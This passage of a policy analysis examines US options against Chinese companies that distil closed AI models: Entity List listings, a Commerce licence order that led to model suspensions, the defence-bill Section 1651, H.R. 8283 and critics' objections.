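American exporters need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The US government had not added any company to the list for distillation by 15 October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later.

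Zhipu has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, but the stated reason was its role in modernising China's military. More than a year and a half later, the company released GLM 5.3, the leading open-weight model for hacking. The restrictions did not prevent this release, though they may have delayed it or made the model less capable.

An article in Just Security proposes that the US government list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The legal standard is low, requiring only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. But listed companies can rent computing power through intermediaries or abroad, and some Chinese technology companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing. The article therefore proposes that the government next ban American cloud companies from renting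 the three companies computing power for AI training, and then freeze the three companies' assets if they continue distilling. Pressure would ease if they stopped distilling and dismantled their false accounts, but the suggested conditions don't include better safeguards on their models.

Chip restrictions could make distillation more attractive as a substitute for computing power, although they would also leave a company with less computing power to train on the outputs of closed models. The restrictions therefore work better alongside tighter control of access to those models.

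Penalties can also deter future distillation, even when they come too late to stop a particular release. A company that expects to lose chips, investors and foreign customers may decide that training on another model's outputs is not worth the risk. So far, the government has threatened such penalties for distillation but has not imposed them.

The Commerce Department has cut off access to closed models in advance once, when its order led to the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required a licence for any foreign person to use the models, and Anthropic suspended them because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Unlike a penalty imposed after a distilled model is released, the suspension stopped distillers from collecting new answers from the two models, but it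 also cut off every legitimate customer.

### Section 1651 and government purchasing

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 explicitly mentions distillation. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that it would bar the Defense Department from buying or using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. The ban would also cover "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model by methods such as fine-tuning or distillation. By 15 October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The 2026 defence law already bars the department from using DeepSeek's systems (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions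 in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

This rule on derivatives would mainly affect American companies that build on Chinese models, as Cursor did with Kimi 2.5. It does not address the White House's accusation that Chinese companies derive their models from American ones. Kimi K3 would fall under the ban because Moonshot made it, whether or not Moonshot used Claude's answers. Another bill, H.R. 10670, would extend a similar ban to the whole federal government, including software that relies on the restricted models.

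Such bans may reduce the commercial value of Chinese open-weight models, but people who want to misuse the models could still download them. The same is true of a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Objections to restricting distillation

Critics point out that American companies trained their own models on other people's work. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department supported OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers, arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. About a week later, American security agencies published their advisory against Chinese distillation. Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*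 that the government's two positions are inconsistent.

Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue American developers. It adds that the government has a security interest in keeping these capabilities from China's military, whatever American companies did. The fraud is a good reason to act against fraudulent access, but it doesn't show that all training on outputs is theft. The article concedes that American developers may have broken websites' terms when they collected training data. Klaassen's objection to H.R. 8283 is strongest where the bill treats a breach of terms as sufficient, even if the distiller used a genuine account. However, a model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not its developer obtained the training data fairly.

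*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes concerns that H.R. 8283 relies too heavily on terms of service, which vary between companies and can change often. A provider could make more conduct punishable by editing its terms. Distillation is also an ordinary research method, so researchers at a Chinese university who trained a small model on a few thousand answers could fall under the same definition as a company running thousands of false accounts.

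The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect open-source and safety research. This would protect more researchers but also exempt large campaigns that used genuine accounts. The critics also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the attackers list, which would help outsiders judge the accusations.

Some people want American open-weight developers to distil closed models too. Distillation could help these developers catch up with the closed frontier. But a stronger American release without durable safeguards would give misusers another capable model.

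A provider could license its outputs on the condition that the developer of the student model removes hazardous training data and tests the model's safeguards against retraining before publishing the weights. H.R. 8283 would allow this because it does not cover authorised training. The licence would bind only developers who signed it, and people seeking to misuse a model could still use a Chinese one without safeguards if it was just as capable.
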